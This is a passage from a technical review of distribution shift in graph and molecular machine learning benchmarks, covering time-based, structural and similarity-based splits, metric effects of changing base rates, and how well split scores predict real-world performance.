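Hiding the later workers during training also helped some models. LightGBM-NFA and GraphSAGE both gained almost 14 points in this inductive version, although Bazhenov and colleagues found that models generally do worse in the inductive setting. The cause of these gains is unclear.

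Such large changes are not typical of GraphLand. On seven of the ten datasets, the best of the four GNNs is the same under the random and time-based splits. The best model changes on the other three, but on web-topics and web-fraud the difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so only tolokers-2 shows a clear change. The gaps between models change more often than their order. On hm-prices, the GCN and LightGBM-NFA have nearly the same R² under the random split (79.76% and 79.78%), but under the time-based split the GCN scores 65.20% and LightGBM-NFA 71.36%.

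### Average precision when positives become rarer

Part of the large fall in scores on tolokers-2 would have happened even if the models had ranked the newer workers just as well, because bans were rarer among them. A constant predictor's average precision equals the share of positives, in this case banned workers, which was 21.82% in the whole network and 8.61% in the newest quarter of workers.

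Suppose a model flags a share $t$ of the banned workers and a share $f$ of the others. If $\pi$ is the share of all workers who were banned, the precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

With $t$ at 60% and $f$ at 10%, precision is 63% at the old ban rate and 36% at the new one. The model separates banned workers from others equally well in both cases, but banned workers are a smaller share of the total at the new rate, so there are more false alarms for each correct alarm.

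Average precision is the average of this quantity as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. For a model with $f = t^3$, it works out as

$$\text{AP} = \frac{\arctan\sqrt{r}}{\sqrt{r}}, \qquad r = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

which is 57.3% at the old ban rate and 39.1% at the new one. The ROC-AUC is 75% at both, because it does not depend on $\pi$.

The same approach gives a rough estimate for the real models. For the table below, we assume $f = t^k$, choose $k$ to match each model's score under the random split, and then lower the ban rate to 8.61%.

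| Model | Random | Same ranking ability, fewer bans | Actual time-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.5 | 43 | 46.7 |
| GAT | 63.8 | 47 | 38.6 |
| GT | 60.3 | 43 | 34.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 58.4 | 40 | 17.1 |

On this estimate, the GCN ranked the newer workers at least as well as it ranked a random sample. The lower ban rate explains all of its 14-point fall, about two-thirds of GAT's and less than half of GraphSAGE's. The estimate depends on the assumed relation between $f$ and $t$. A model that placed 40% of the banned workers at the very top and ranked the rest at random would also score about 60% under the random split, but it would score 50% at the lower ban rate. By that standard, the GCN ranked the newer workers slightly worse than the random sample.

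Dividing average precision by the share of positives overcorrects for changes in that share. The model with $f = t^3$ scores 2.6 times the constant predictor at the old ban rate and 4.5 times at the new one, although its ability has not changed. On web-fraud, positives fell from 0.66% to 0.15% of websites. GraphSAGE's average precision fell from 20.47% to 16.01%, but rose from 31 to 107 times that of the constant predictor. Neither comparison establishes whether its ranking got better or worse.

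A fair comparison could report ROC-AUC alongside average precision, or recompute both average precisions with the same $\pi$. Both need only the saved predictions. Researchers could also compare the two models on the same newer workers, as in the *WILDS* control. This would also rule out differences in how difficult the test workers are to classify. But a random test set would contain only about 60 banned workers from the newest quarter, so the comparison would need several random splits.

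The lower score still matters to a fraud team, because if bans become rarer, its staff will investigate more innocent people for each offender they find. The right response depends on why the score fell. Retraining on newer workers may restore a model's ranking ability, but it cannot make offenders more common. As with protein functions, some labels may also be missing, because moderators may not have caught every offender among the new workers yet.

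Accuracy has a milder version of the same problem. On web-topics, the constant predictor's accuracy fell from 28.36% to 23.28%, so a change in the mix of topics may account for some of the GCN's 10.7-point loss. On hm-categories it stayed at about 19.5%, so the large losses there are harder to attribute to a change in the mix of categories.

### Foundation models on random splits

Bazhenov and colleagues also tested four graph foundation models under the time-based splits. Pretraining on other graphs did not prevent large drops in performance. AnyGraph's accuracy on pokec-regions fell from 27.67% to 9.20%, and OpenGraph's average precision on tolokers-2 fell from 44.62% to 9.12%, barely above the constant predictor. Three of the four models adapt to a new graph through the labelled examples in their input instead of further training, so their scores were the same in the inductive version.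 This would be an advantage in a growing network if the models were more accurate.

Newer foundation models are much more accurate, at least under random splits. *GraphPFN* (Eremeev, Platonov and colleagues, 2025) starts from LimiX, a foundation model for tables, adds layers that pass information along edges, and trains those layers on 1.6 million synthetic graphs. Given a graph with some labelled nodes, the model predicts the remaining labels in one pass, and users can also fine-tune it. *A Fair Evaluation of Graph Foundation Models for Node Property Prediction* (Platonov, Bazhenov and colleagues, 2026) compares nine foundation models with carefully tuned GNNs on ten GraphLand datasets. Fine-tuned GraphPFN came first on all ten. On hm-categories, for example, it reached 78.67%, compared with 73.46% for the best GNN.

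Both comparisons on GraphLand used a random split with 10% of nodes for training, although seven of the ten datasets in the 2026 comparison also have a time-based split. Results on the time-based splits would be useful because GraphPFN may have learned to rely on labelled and unlabelled nodes being alike. In pretraining, it receives the labels of a random set of nodes in each synthetic graph and learns to predict the rest, so it is trained on random splits millions of times. Eremeev and colleagues could test this fairly easily, because their generator adds some of the nodes to each synthetic graph one at a time. They could hide the labels of the nodes added last, which would train the model to predict later nodes from earlier ones.

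Other recent work on GraphLand has used the same split. *Turning Tabular Foundation Models into Graph Foundation Models* (2025) used it for GraphPFN's predecessor. In *Cluster Attention for Graph Machine Learning*, Platonov and Prokhorenkova (2026) let each node draw on all the others in its cluster, which raised the GCN's accuracy on pokec-regions from 34.99% to 48.88%. GraphSAGE lost more than half its accuracy on newer users in this dataset, so it would be worth knowing how much of this large gain remains when the GCN is tested on them.

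### Time-based splits of tables

Research on tabular data, where rows are separate items with no edges between them, has gone further in testing whether time changes the ranking of models. Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024), in *TabReD*, examined 100 datasets from existing benchmarks. They judged that 53 of those without other faults could change over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a time-based split. They assembled eight industrial datasets with timestamps, on tasks such as predicting house prices, loan defaults and delivery times.

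To isolate the effect of the split, Rubachev and colleagues made three time-based splits of each dataset with a sliding window, and three random splits of the same sizes. They trained four types of model 15 times on each split. XGBoost, another program based on decision trees, lost some or all of its lead over neural networks under the time-based splits on six of the eight datasets. They suggest that it may benefit from information that leaks between neighbouring dates when the split is random. Results also generally varied more between runs under the time-based splits, as they did on tolokers-2. Because the comparison uses three time windows, it is better evidence about model rankings than GraphLand's, which uses a single cut-off date.

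TabR, a neural network that looks up similar training rows before making a prediction, beat strong tree-based models on older benchmarks. On TabReD it ranked slightly below a plain MLP on average. This may be because similar rows from the past have out-of-date labels, which would be a concept shift, although TabReD's datasets also have many more features than the older ones. *TabDivER* (2026) describes the same problem for tabular foundation models and tries to reduce it by retrieving a more varied set of past examples. On six TabReD datasets, this raised the average accuracy of one such model, TabPFN-v2, from 84.4% to 85.0%, but lowered that of another, TabICL, from 86.0% to 85.6%.

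Giving models information about time has worked better. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) adjusts how a neural network processes each feature based on the row's date. It reports the first neural network to beat tree-based models consistently on TabReD's time-based splits. It also reports that a plain MLP improved the most, by about 2%.

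## Which differences between training and test nodes cost accuracy

Splitting by date or sales rank makes training and test nodes differ in many ways at once. Newer papers have fewer citations than older ones and cover different subjects, so either difference could explain why a model does worse on them. Some researchers have measured how training and test nodes differ in existing benchmarks, and others have built new splits based on one chosen property.

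### Measured differences in the OGB splits

The year before *GraphLand*, Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts*, compared the positions of training and test nodes in three OGB networks. One of their measures is PageRank, originally a way of ranking web pages. It is the share of time that a random walker spends at a node, if at each step the walker follows a random edge with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise jumps to a random node:

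$$\pi_i = (1-\alpha)\sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{\pi_j}{d_j} + \alpha p_i$$

$d_j$ is the number of connections of node $j$, and $p_i$ is the probability that a jump ends at node $i$, normally the same for all nodes. In the three-node row A–B–C, with $\alpha = 0.2$, the walker spends 48% of the time at B and 26% each at A and C.

Another measure is the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a node's neighbours that have an edge between them. Four neighbours form six pairs, so if three of those pairs have an edge, the node's coefficient is 0.5.

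In ogbn-arxiv, the training papers tend to have a higher PageRank than the test papers, because older papers have had longer to collect citations. Clustering is higher among the training proteins than the test proteins in ogbn-proteins, but lower among the training products than the test products in ogbn-products. This may be because the training products are bestsellers, which customers buy alongside many unrelated things.

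The mix of labels can change as well. Gu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Prune-and-Reconstruct*, measured this for ogbn-products with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of category $k$ in two sets of products, and $M_k$ is the average of the two shares, then

$$JS(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k \ln\frac{P_k}{M_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k \ln\frac{Q_k}{M_k}$$

The result is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. It is zero when the two mixes are identical and 0.693 when they share no category. With two categories, a change from 78% and 22% to 50% each gives 0.043.

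The divergence between the training and test products is 0.042 nats, but between the training and validation products it is only 0.0003. A standard inequality turns these figures into limits on $V$, the share of products that would have to change category to make the two mixes equal:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[(1+V)\ln(1+V) + (1-V)\ln(1-V)\right] \le JS(P,Q)$$

$V$ is at most 29% for the test set and 2.4% for the validation set. If a model's accuracy within each category stayed the same, a change in the category mix could move its overall accuracy by at most $V$ times the difference in accuracy between its best and worst categories. For the validation set, that is less than 2.5 points, however badly the model does on categories that are rare among bestsellers. Validation accuracy therefore cannot be used to detect a loss from the changed mix. It is also little help in detecting other effects of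 popularity, because the validation products sell nearly as well as the training products.

Gu and colleagues increased the number of labelled training products from 16,000 to 120,000, keeping the category proportions fixed. Validation accuracy rose from about 81% to 86%, while test accuracy stayed at about 61%. They attribute this to differences in popularity and category mix between the training and test products. The experiment shows that the low test accuracy was not simply due to a shortage of labelled bestsellers, but it does not separate the effects of popularity and category mix. Weighting the test products to match the training category mix would show how much accuracy is still lost when the mix is the same.

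Label shift may not be the main cause of the 9.7-point drop in GraphSAGE's accuracy from a random split to the sales-rank split. Training and test labels diverge more on ogbn-arxiv, by 0.072 nats, yet the GCN's accuracy there was only 1.8 points lower on the date split than on a random split.

### Covariate and concept shift in the same data

*GOOD* takes an attribute that should not determine the label, such as the size of a molecule, and builds three versions of the dataset. The first is a random split. The covariate version sorts the items by the attribute and puts different ranges of values into the training, validation and test sets. In the concept version, every set contains the same range of values, but their relation to the label changes between sets.

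In the covariate version of a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, the training digits have five colours, the validation digits a sixth and the test digits a seventh. In the concept version, each colour appears mostly with one digit in the training set but is unrelated to the digit in the test set. An ordinarily trained GNN classified 90.0% of held-out digits correctly when colours matched digits as they did in training, and 42.9% when they did not.

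Researchers can't alter the attributes of real data such as molecules, so *GOOD* creates the concept shift by selection. It assigns each item to a set with a probability that depends on both the item's attribute and its label. This selection also changes the distribution of inputs, so the concept versions contain some covariate shift too.

The benchmark has 11 datasets, 17 choices of attribute and 51 splits. The table gives results for ordinary training on some of the real datasets. "Same" results are on held-out items similar to the training data, and "shifted" results are on the test set. The metric is ROC-AUC for HIV, average precision for PCBA and accuracy for the citation networks.

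| Dataset and attribute | No shift | Covariate, same | Covariate, shifted | Concept, same | Concept, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, scaffold | 80.9 | 82.8 | 69.6 | 84.2 | 72.3 |
| HIV, molecule size | 80.9 | 83.7 | 59.9 | 88.1 | 63.3 |
| PCBA, scaffold | 33.8 | 33.5 | 16.9 | 26.0 | 21.6 |
| Cora, connections | 69.4 | 72.3 | 56.3 | 68.7 | 60.5 |
| Arxiv, date | 73.0 | 72.7 | 71.1 | 74.8 | 67.3 |
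| Arxiv, connections | 73.0 | 77.5 | 58.9 | 75.3 | 63.0 |

The last two rows use the same papers, task and type of model. In the covariate version, holding out papers by date lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while holding them out by number of connections lowered it by 18.6. The choice of attribute used to split the data can evidently matter far more than the choice of dataset.

Neither covariate shift nor concept shift is consistently worse. Covariate shift reduced performance four times as much as concept shift on PCBA, but less than a quarter as much on arXiv papers split by date. Whoever builds the split also chooses how strong the concept shift is, so these figures don't show which kind does more damage in practice.

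Part of the 18.6-point OOD drop for connections arises because the training groups are easy. The model scored 77.5% on held-out papers from those groups, 4.5 points above its score on the random split. Measured from the random-split score, the drop is 14.1 points.

*GOOD* also compared two kinds of validation data for choosing the final version of a model, data from the training groups and shifted data. The shifted data led to a better test score on 31 of the 34 shifted splits. Most of the gains were small, but on the concept version of HIV split by size, the model chosen with data from the training groups scored 44.8%. It ranked the test molecules worse than chance, even though it had looked fine on familiar ones. Choosing with shifted data raised the score to 63.3%.

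### Popularity, locality and density

Most datasets lack a date or a species, but every graph has a structure, so Bazhenov and colleagues also built splits from the structure alone. They ranked the nodes by one of three properties, trained on nodes from the half with the highest values, and tested on the others:

- The popularity split uses PageRank. It imitates labelling the most important web pages or the most-cited papers first.
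- The locality split uses personalised PageRank, in which the walker always jumps back to the same node, here the one with the highest ordinary PageRank. The training nodes then all lie near that node, like pages found by a crawler that follows links. In the A–B–C example, a walker who always returns to A spends 38% of the time at A and only 18% at C.
- The density split uses the clustering coefficient, so the neighbours of training nodes are often connected to each other and those of test nodes seldom are.

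On eight networks, they compared a GCN's accuracy on the test nodes with its accuracy on held-out nodes from the training half. They report each loss as a percentage of the accuracy on the held-out nodes. Under the locality split of the citation network CoraML, for example, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 72.1%, a drop of 12.3 points, which they report as 14.6%. They later repeated the test with smaller held-out parts.

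| Share of nodes outside the training group | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 1.0% | 10.6% |

With half of the nodes held out, accuracy fell most when the training nodes all came from one region of the network. The size of this drop varied widely between graphs. The GCN lost 30.9% of its accuracy on a network of photography products on Amazon, the worst case, but only 1.2% on a network of computer science co-authors.

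When only a tenth of the nodes were held out, the accuracy loss from the locality shift almost vanished, because the training nodes covered nearly every region. This agrees with the bound of Ma and colleagues, in which the error depends on how far the test nodes are from the nearest training node. The losses from the popularity and density shifts grew, because the test set contained only the most extreme nodes. How the shifts rank by difficulty therefore depends on how much data is held out.

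Distance may not fully explain the accuracy lost under the locality split. In the three networks that Bazhenov and colleagues examined closely, the locality split also changed the mix of classes the most, while the popularity split barely changed it.

On ogbn-products, which OGB splits by sales rank, the GCN lost just 2.9% of its accuracy under the popularity split, whether they held out half the products or a tenth. Poor connectivity therefore seems to explain little of the much larger loss on products that sell badly, although training on the better-connected half is a milder restriction than training on the top 8% by sales. Under the density split, the GCN lost 15.6% when they held out a tenth of the products. But that split trains on products with high clustering, and OGB's training products have low clustering, so this loss is weak evidence about OGB's split.

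Users could tolerate some loss of accuracy if the model's confidence fell with it. Bazhenov and colleagues tested whether it does by using the spread of the predicted probabilities to tell test nodes from nodes like the training data. The ROC-AUC averaged 81% for popularity and 86% for locality, but 52% for density, about the same as guessing. They attribute the density result to a known limit of standard GNNs, which cannot count triangles and so cannot detect the change in density.

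### Low-degree nodes and later papers

GRL-Safety, a May 2026 benchmark by Guo and colleagues, includes shifts in degree (a node's number of connections) and in time. It covers twelve methods, from models that use only edges to graph foundation models. For the degree shift, Guo and colleagues trained on the better-connected majority of nodes in six networks and tested on the least-connected nodes. GraphMAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden node features, had the smallest average drop, at 6.75 points. DeepWalk and node2vec had the largest drops because they cannot use node features to compensate when a node has few edges.

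On the arXiv date split, OFA had the smallest drop instead. The order of the methods also changed between datasets with the same kind of shift. Guo and colleagues tested ten of the methods on two knowledge graphs (networks of facts), with some of the candidate answers held out of training. They measured mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of one divided by the rank of the correct answer. OFA came last on one graph, with an MRR of 0.075, and first on the other, with 0.186.

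Having few neighbours probably explains only part of the accuracy drop on low-degree nodes. When Guo and colleagues deleted half of all edges at random, GAT's accuracy fell by only 1.5 points on average across four networks. Nodes that naturally have few connections may also differ in their features or in the mix of labels, which random deletion does not change.

### Splits that hold out kinds of links

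In link prediction, each example is a pair of nodes, so a split can depend on how the two nodes relate. *Towards Understanding Link Predictor Generalizability Under Distribution Shifts* (Revolinsky, Shomer and Tang, 2024) introduced LPShift, which splits links by the number of neighbours the two nodes share, the length of the shortest path between them, or the product of their degrees. In one version, the nodes joined by training links share no neighbours, those joined by validation links share one, and those joined by test links share two or more. This is a "forward" split, which goes from less shared structure to more, and a "backward" split reverses the order.

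They applied LPShift to three OGB networks and compared the scores with those from HeaRT, an existing evaluation that tests models on the same networks using realistic false links. The table gives the average percentage change in MRR for a GCN and for resource allocation, a fixed formula that counts two nodes' shared neighbours, giving more weight to those with few connections.

| Network and property | GCN, forward | GCN, backward | Formula, forward | Formula, backward |
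|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbl-ppa, shared neighbours | −69 | −91 | −84 | −97 |
| ogbl-ppa, connections | −84 | −90 | −89 | −79 |
| ogbl-ddi, shared neighbours | −66 | −91 | −51 | −94 |
| ogbl-collab, shared neighbours | −6 | −70 | +9 | −75 |
| ogbl-collab, connections | −18 | −7 | +4 | +42 |

Much of the fall in scores must come from the test links being harder to predict from the edges that remain, although Revolinsky and colleagues interpret it as the models failing to generalise. The formula has no trained weights, so it cannot have overfitted to the training links, yet on the two denser networks its score fell about as sharply as the GCN's.

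Constructing the split this way removes information from the training graph. Suppose a test link joins $u$ and $v$, which share the neighbour $w$. The three nodes form a triangle, so $u$ and $w$ share $v$, and $v$ and $w$ share $u$. If the training set accepts only links without shared neighbours, it loses the edges $u$–$w$ and $v$–$w$ as well. In the training graph, $u$ and $v$ then no longer share $w$, which was evidence for their link. On this split of ogbl-collab, counting shared neighbours gave an MRR of about 1%.

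A shift can also make the test easier. LPFormer, a transformer for link prediction, more than doubled its MRR on ogbl-collab when the test links joined well-connected researchers.

### Training methods designed for shifted data

Many researchers have tried to reduce these losses by changing how a model trains. Zhu and colleagues proposed a method for the case where the labelled nodes come from a small part of the graph. It minimises

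$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \beta_i\, \ell(y_i, f(x_i)) + \lambda\, d(Z_{\text{train}}, Z_{\text{random}})$$

The first term is the usual loss $\ell$ over the $M$ labelled nodes, with weights $\beta_i$ that make those nodes more representative of the whole graph. The second term penalises, with strength $\lambda$, the difference $d$ between the model's representations of the labelled nodes and of a random sample of nodes. We calculate $d$ from the means of the two sets of representations and their next four statistical moments, such as the variance. The random sample doesn't need labels.

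In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the method recovered at least about 40% of the accuracy lost to biased labels on small networks, and 30%, or 2 points, on ogbn-arxiv. *GOOD* then tested it on its two covariate-shift versions of the arXiv data, where it scored 0.3 and 1.4 points below ordinary training. One likely reason is that the unlabelled data differed. Zhu and colleagues sampled theirs from the graph on which they wanted predictions, while *GOOD* used its shifted validation data, which also differ from the test data.

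*GOOD* compared nine such methods with ordinary training, though it did not test all nine on every dataset. The table gives the best of their results on the shifted test data for some of the splits.

| Split | Ordinary training | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Arxiv, date, covariate | 71.1 | 71.3 (Mixup) |
| Arxiv, connections, covariate | 58.9 | 59.1 (GroupDRO) |
| Cora, connections, covariate | 56.3 | 58.2 (Mixup) |
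| HIV, scaffold, covariate | 69.6 | 70.8 (VREx) |
| HIV, size, concept | 63.3 | 72.6 (DIR) |
| WebKB, university, covariate | 14.3 | 24.6 (EERM) |

Mixup trains on blends of pairs of examples, GroupDRO concentrates on the training group with the highest loss, and VREx penalises differences in loss between groups. DIR is designed to find the part of each graph that determines the label, and EERM, Wu and colleagues' method, uses artificial environments.

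The large gains are real but did not carry over to other splits. DIR gained over nine points on the concept version of HIV by size but lost almost three on the covariate version of the same data. On the arXiv papers, no method beat ordinary training by more than 0.3 points on any of the four shifted splits, although there were up to 18.6 points to recover. Choosing the best of several methods after seeing the results also overstates their benefit, because some will come out ahead by chance. *GOOD* concludes that the methods help, but not significantly.

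Bazhenov and colleagues reached a similar result on their structural splits. They ranked six approaches by accuracy on the shifted nodes and averaged the ranks over seven networks, so lower is better:

| Approach | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Ensemble | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Mixup | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| EERM | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| DANN | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
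| Deep CORAL | 4.1 | 4.7 | 3.9 |

The best results came from Mixup and the ensemble, which combines several copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. Both are general ways to improve a model and don't use groups or environments. DANN and Deep CORAL, which try to make the representations of different groups similar, did about as well as ordinary training. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Bazhenov and colleagues ran ordinary training and the ensemble in their own code and the other four methods in *GOOD*'s.

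The model also did better with an MLP in place of its first graph layer, connections that skip layers, and GraphSAGE's way of combining neighbours. On shifted nodes, this modified model beat the original on five of the seven networks under the popularity and density splits, and never did significantly worse under those splits. On CoraML the gains were modest, at 2 points for the density split and half a point for the locality split.

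In link prediction, methods meant to improve generalisation rarely helped on LPShift's forward splits, and some made results much worse. GroupDRO lowered the GCN's MRR by 12 points on one group of ogbl-collab splits. Results were better on some backward splits. For example, adding likely missing edges to the graph before training raised the BUDDY model's MRR by 7.5 points on ogbl-ddi.

Another option is to change the test graph without changing the trained model. In *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) adjust the test nodes' features and delete some edges. They choose these changes so that each node's representation stays similar when more edges are randomly removed, but differs from one computed with shuffled features. They report gains of up to 2.8% over the best alternative under distribution shift. The procedure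 uses no test labels, so it cannot directly detect a concept shift.

GRL-Safety doesn't test training methods of this kind. But even the best model loses ten points on later arXiv papers, so Guo and colleagues conclude that choosing among existing models is not enough and that the field needs new training objectives.

### Separating shift from difficulty

A low score on held-out nodes may only mean that those nodes are hard to classify. GRL-Safety's fairness tests suggest that this is often true of nodes with few connections. The tests impose no degree shift and compare accuracy on the best-connected and least-connected fifths of the test nodes. Most methods did better on the well-connected nodes in all four of the networks that Guo and colleagues highlight. For one foundation model, GFT, the difference was 14.6 points on a network of Wikipedia articles and 3.6 on a network of photography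 products. Some of the drop in accuracy under the degree shift therefore probably occurs because the test nodes are harder to classify, regardless of which nodes had labels.

The control from *WILDS*, a second model trained partly on the test group, can separate this difficulty from the shift. Let $f_a$ be the original model, $f_m$ the model with mixed training data, $H$ the held-out items from the training groups, and $T$ a set of test-group items that neither model trained on. The OOD drop then splits in two:

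$$S(f_a,H) - S(f_a,T) = \underbrace{S(f_a,H) - S(f_m,T)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{S(f_m,T) - S(f_a,T)}_{\text{shift}}$$

Suppose the original model scores 88 on familiar species and 75 on a new one, and the mixed model scores 80 on the new one. Then eight points of the 13-point gap come from the new species being harder to predict, and five come from the shift between training and test data.

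In a graph, labelling part of a test group gives many of its other nodes labelled neighbours, and a model can also exploit cues that only work within that group. The shift term then measures what a user would gain by labelling part of the new group. A better training method without those labels may never recover all of that gain.

For OGB's larger molecular dataset, *WILDS* used only a random split, so the 7.4-point difference between splits combines the effect of distribution shift with any difference in how hard the two test sets are. A fairer comparison would score the random-split model only on molecules in both the random and scaffold test sets. About 4,400 molecules would be in both, with at most roughly 60 positives for an average property, so researchers would need to combine several random splits.

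Hu and colleagues did not publish the control for the species or sales-rank splits either, so the rough estimates made earlier are all we have. A proper control on ogbn-proteins would move the labels of about half of the 25,000 test proteins into the training set, remove the same number of labels from the training species, and score the original and retrained models on the remaining test proteins. OGB supplies the labels of all proteins, so this would need only new lists of node numbers and retraining.

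## Whether a harder split predicts performance in use

Even when a drop comes entirely from distribution shift, it may be larger or smaller than the drop users will see. In the earlier example with two cues, the model that relied on the species-specific cue was right 95% of the time in familiar species and 50% of the time in new ones. If a fifth of future proteins come from new species, its accuracy in use will be 86%. The random split overstates that figure by 9 points, and the species split understates it by 36.

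A split estimates performance in use only if its test items differ from the training items in the same way that future items will differ from the labelled data. A realistic split does not always give a lower score than a random split. On GraphLand's advertising network, for example, the GNNs did better on later devices than on a random sample. Checking whether a split is realistic requires labels for the future items, which few graph benchmarks have. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and from drug discovery, where chemists eventually test many of the compounds that models had made predictions about.

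### A simulated production set

Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *ReLaG*, simulated the whole process with peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. They generated 100 pairs of datasets, each with 15,000 peptides in 1,000 families. Each family descends from its own random ancestor by repeated mutation. They treated one dataset in each pair as labelled data and split it into training and test sets. They treated the other as production data, the data that users would run the finished model on.

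Under a random split, the model's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.86 on the test set but at 0.74 in production. Families had 15 members on average, so 98.4% of the random test peptides were close to at least one training peptide. Three methods that try to keep related peptides together all gave test correlations within 0.01 of the production correlation, on average.

This agreement arises largely because all the production families in the simulation are new, so a test set of new families is bound to resemble them. If the production peptides had come from the same 1,000 families as the labelled ones, the random split would have been accurate and the other three would have been too pessimistic. The simulation shows how large the error can be when future items belong to new groups, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

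ReLaG's own splitting method has four steps:

1. Choose a distance between items, such as the share of positions at which two aligned sequences differ.
2. Build a graph by connecting pairs of items that are closer than a threshold $\tau$.
3. Divide this graph into communities, which are groups with more internal edges than chance would produce.
4. Assign whole communities to the training or test set at random.

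For the third step, the method maximises

$$\sum_c \left[e_c - \gamma\,\frac{n_c(n_c-1)}{2}\right]$$

where community $c$ has $n_c$ items and $e_c$ internal edges, and $\gamma$ is the probability that two unrelated items are closer than $\tau$. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.1 and two groups of five items each have six internal edges, with two edges between the groups. Kept apart, each group contributes 6 − 1 = 5, for a total of 10. Merged, they contribute 14 − 4.5 = 9.5, so the method keeps them apart and treats the two connecting edges as coincidence.

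DataSAIL, which Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina published in 2025, instead treats splitting as an optimisation problem. It measures the similarity $s_{ij}$ between items, groups similar items into clusters to make the problem smaller, and searches for the assignment of clusters that minimises the total similarity across the split,

$$\sum_{i \in \text{train}} \sum_{j \in \text{test}} s_{ij}$$

while keeping the sets at the requested sizes. A low total does not guarantee that every test item lacks a close relative in the training set. Suppose a test peptide has one training relative with a similarity of 0.9 and faint similarities of 0.02 to 100 other test peptides. Moving it to the training set would remove 0.9 from the total but add 2, so DataSAIL would leave it where it is. In the simulation, 46.5% of DataSAIL's test peptides were still close to a training peptide, compared with 1.9% for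 ReLaG and none for Hestia, a third method that enforces a minimum distance.

DataSAIL's test scores still matched performance in production as well as the others did. A close training peptide therefore does not always inflate a score, perhaps because one relative left in the training set helps a model much less than a dozen do. This makes the 98.4% figure a less conclusive explanation than it first appears.

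### Similarity splits and species splits

A species split tests predictions for another organism's versions of mostly familiar proteins. For example, it can put human haemoglobin in the training set and the nearly identical mouse haemoglobin in the test set. A similarity split keeps those two together but spreads the other human proteins across both sets, so it tests predictions for unfamiliar proteins from mostly familiar organisms. On ogbn-proteins, where the inputs depend on how thoroughly biologists have studied each species, a similarity split might give higher scores than a species split, because every species could contribute training labels.

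ProteinShake, a collection of protein-structure datasets that Kucera and colleagues released in 2023, offers random, sequence-based and structure-based splits of the same data. The last two group proteins whose sequences or three-dimensional shapes exceed a similarity threshold, and keep each group in one set. The structure-based split is usually stricter, because two related proteins can keep the same shape long after their sequences have diverged.

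Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Protein Structure-Function Relationships through Knowledge-guided Representation Decomposition*, compared random and structure-based splits on twelve tasks, using a GNN with features from a pretrained protein model. The rank correlation between predicted and measured binding strength for proteins and small molecules fell from 0.69 on the random split to 0.35 on the structure-based split. For predicting whether proteins interact, ROC-AUC fell only from 89.2% to 82.1%. Accuracy at recognising a protein's overall fold rose from 80.9% to 86.1%, presumably because the two test sets contain different mixes of folds. None of these tasks has a production set, so the results can't show which split's score is closer to performance in use.

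### Predictions checked against later compounds

Sheridan (2013), in *Time-Split Cross-Validation as a Method for Estimating the Goodness of Prospective Prediction*, compared the R² from three kinds of split with the R² of true prospective predictions, made before the compounds were tested. Random splits gave too high an R², holding out whole classes of similar compounds gave too low an R², and training on earlier compounds and testing on later ones came closest. *Retrospective assessment of rat liver microsomal stability at NCATS* notes that these results came from large datasets at the drug company Merck. Chemists in such a company often make variants of compounds they have already tested, so a test with only unfamiliar classes is harder than predicting the compounds they will make next.

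Almendra and Falcao (2026) examined both similarity and time in *Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation*. They used data on 14 protein targets from ChEMBL, a public database of measured drug activity, to predict which of 43,573 compounds were strongly active. They scored models by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. They also measured how similar each test compound was to its nearest training compound, using the share of the pair's substructures found in both.

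| Test compounds | Typical similarity to nearest training compound | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.750 | 0.72 |
| Random, reduced to the size of the next set | 0.753 | 0.73 |
| Random, without close relatives in training | 0.465 | 0.48 |
| Later publications | 0.287 | 0.19 |
| Later publications, without close relatives | 0.280 | 0.15 |

The random set without close relatives still overstated performance on later compounds by a wide margin. Almendra and Falcao conclude that structural novelty alone does not explain the loss over time. But in their own data, the later compounds were much less similar to the training set than the random compounds that remained after filtering, which could explain much of the difference between 0.48 and 0.19. Comparing random and later compounds at equal similarity to the training set would help to show whether anything besides structural novelty contributes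 to the loss.

The figure of 0.19 may also be a poor forecast of performance at a drug company. The compounds in ChEMBL come from many laboratories working on different chemical series, and a new publication may have little to do with earlier ones. Successive compounds within a single company are probably more alike, so even a time-based split of public data can underestimate how well a model would work for the company's chemists.

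A split may give a wrong estimate of performance and still identify the best model. Suárez-Barro and colleagues' results can be used to check this, because one of their four splits was by publication date. The table gives the MCC in percent, averaged over nine toxicity datasets, for the five models that ranked highest overall.

| Model | Random | Scaffold | Maxmin | Time-based | Time-based, without ClinTox |
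|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPGT | 47.5 | 41.6 | 41.2 | 34.3 | 38.8 |
| CD-MVGNN | 44.7 | 38.9 | 34.3 | 29.7 | 32.1 |
| 3MTox | 43.6 | 39.1 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 36.2 |
| KANO | 43.4 | 37.2 | 36.9 | 26.5 | 30.0 |
| GeoDILI | 40.1 | 38.6 | 34.2 | 37.4 | 38.1 |

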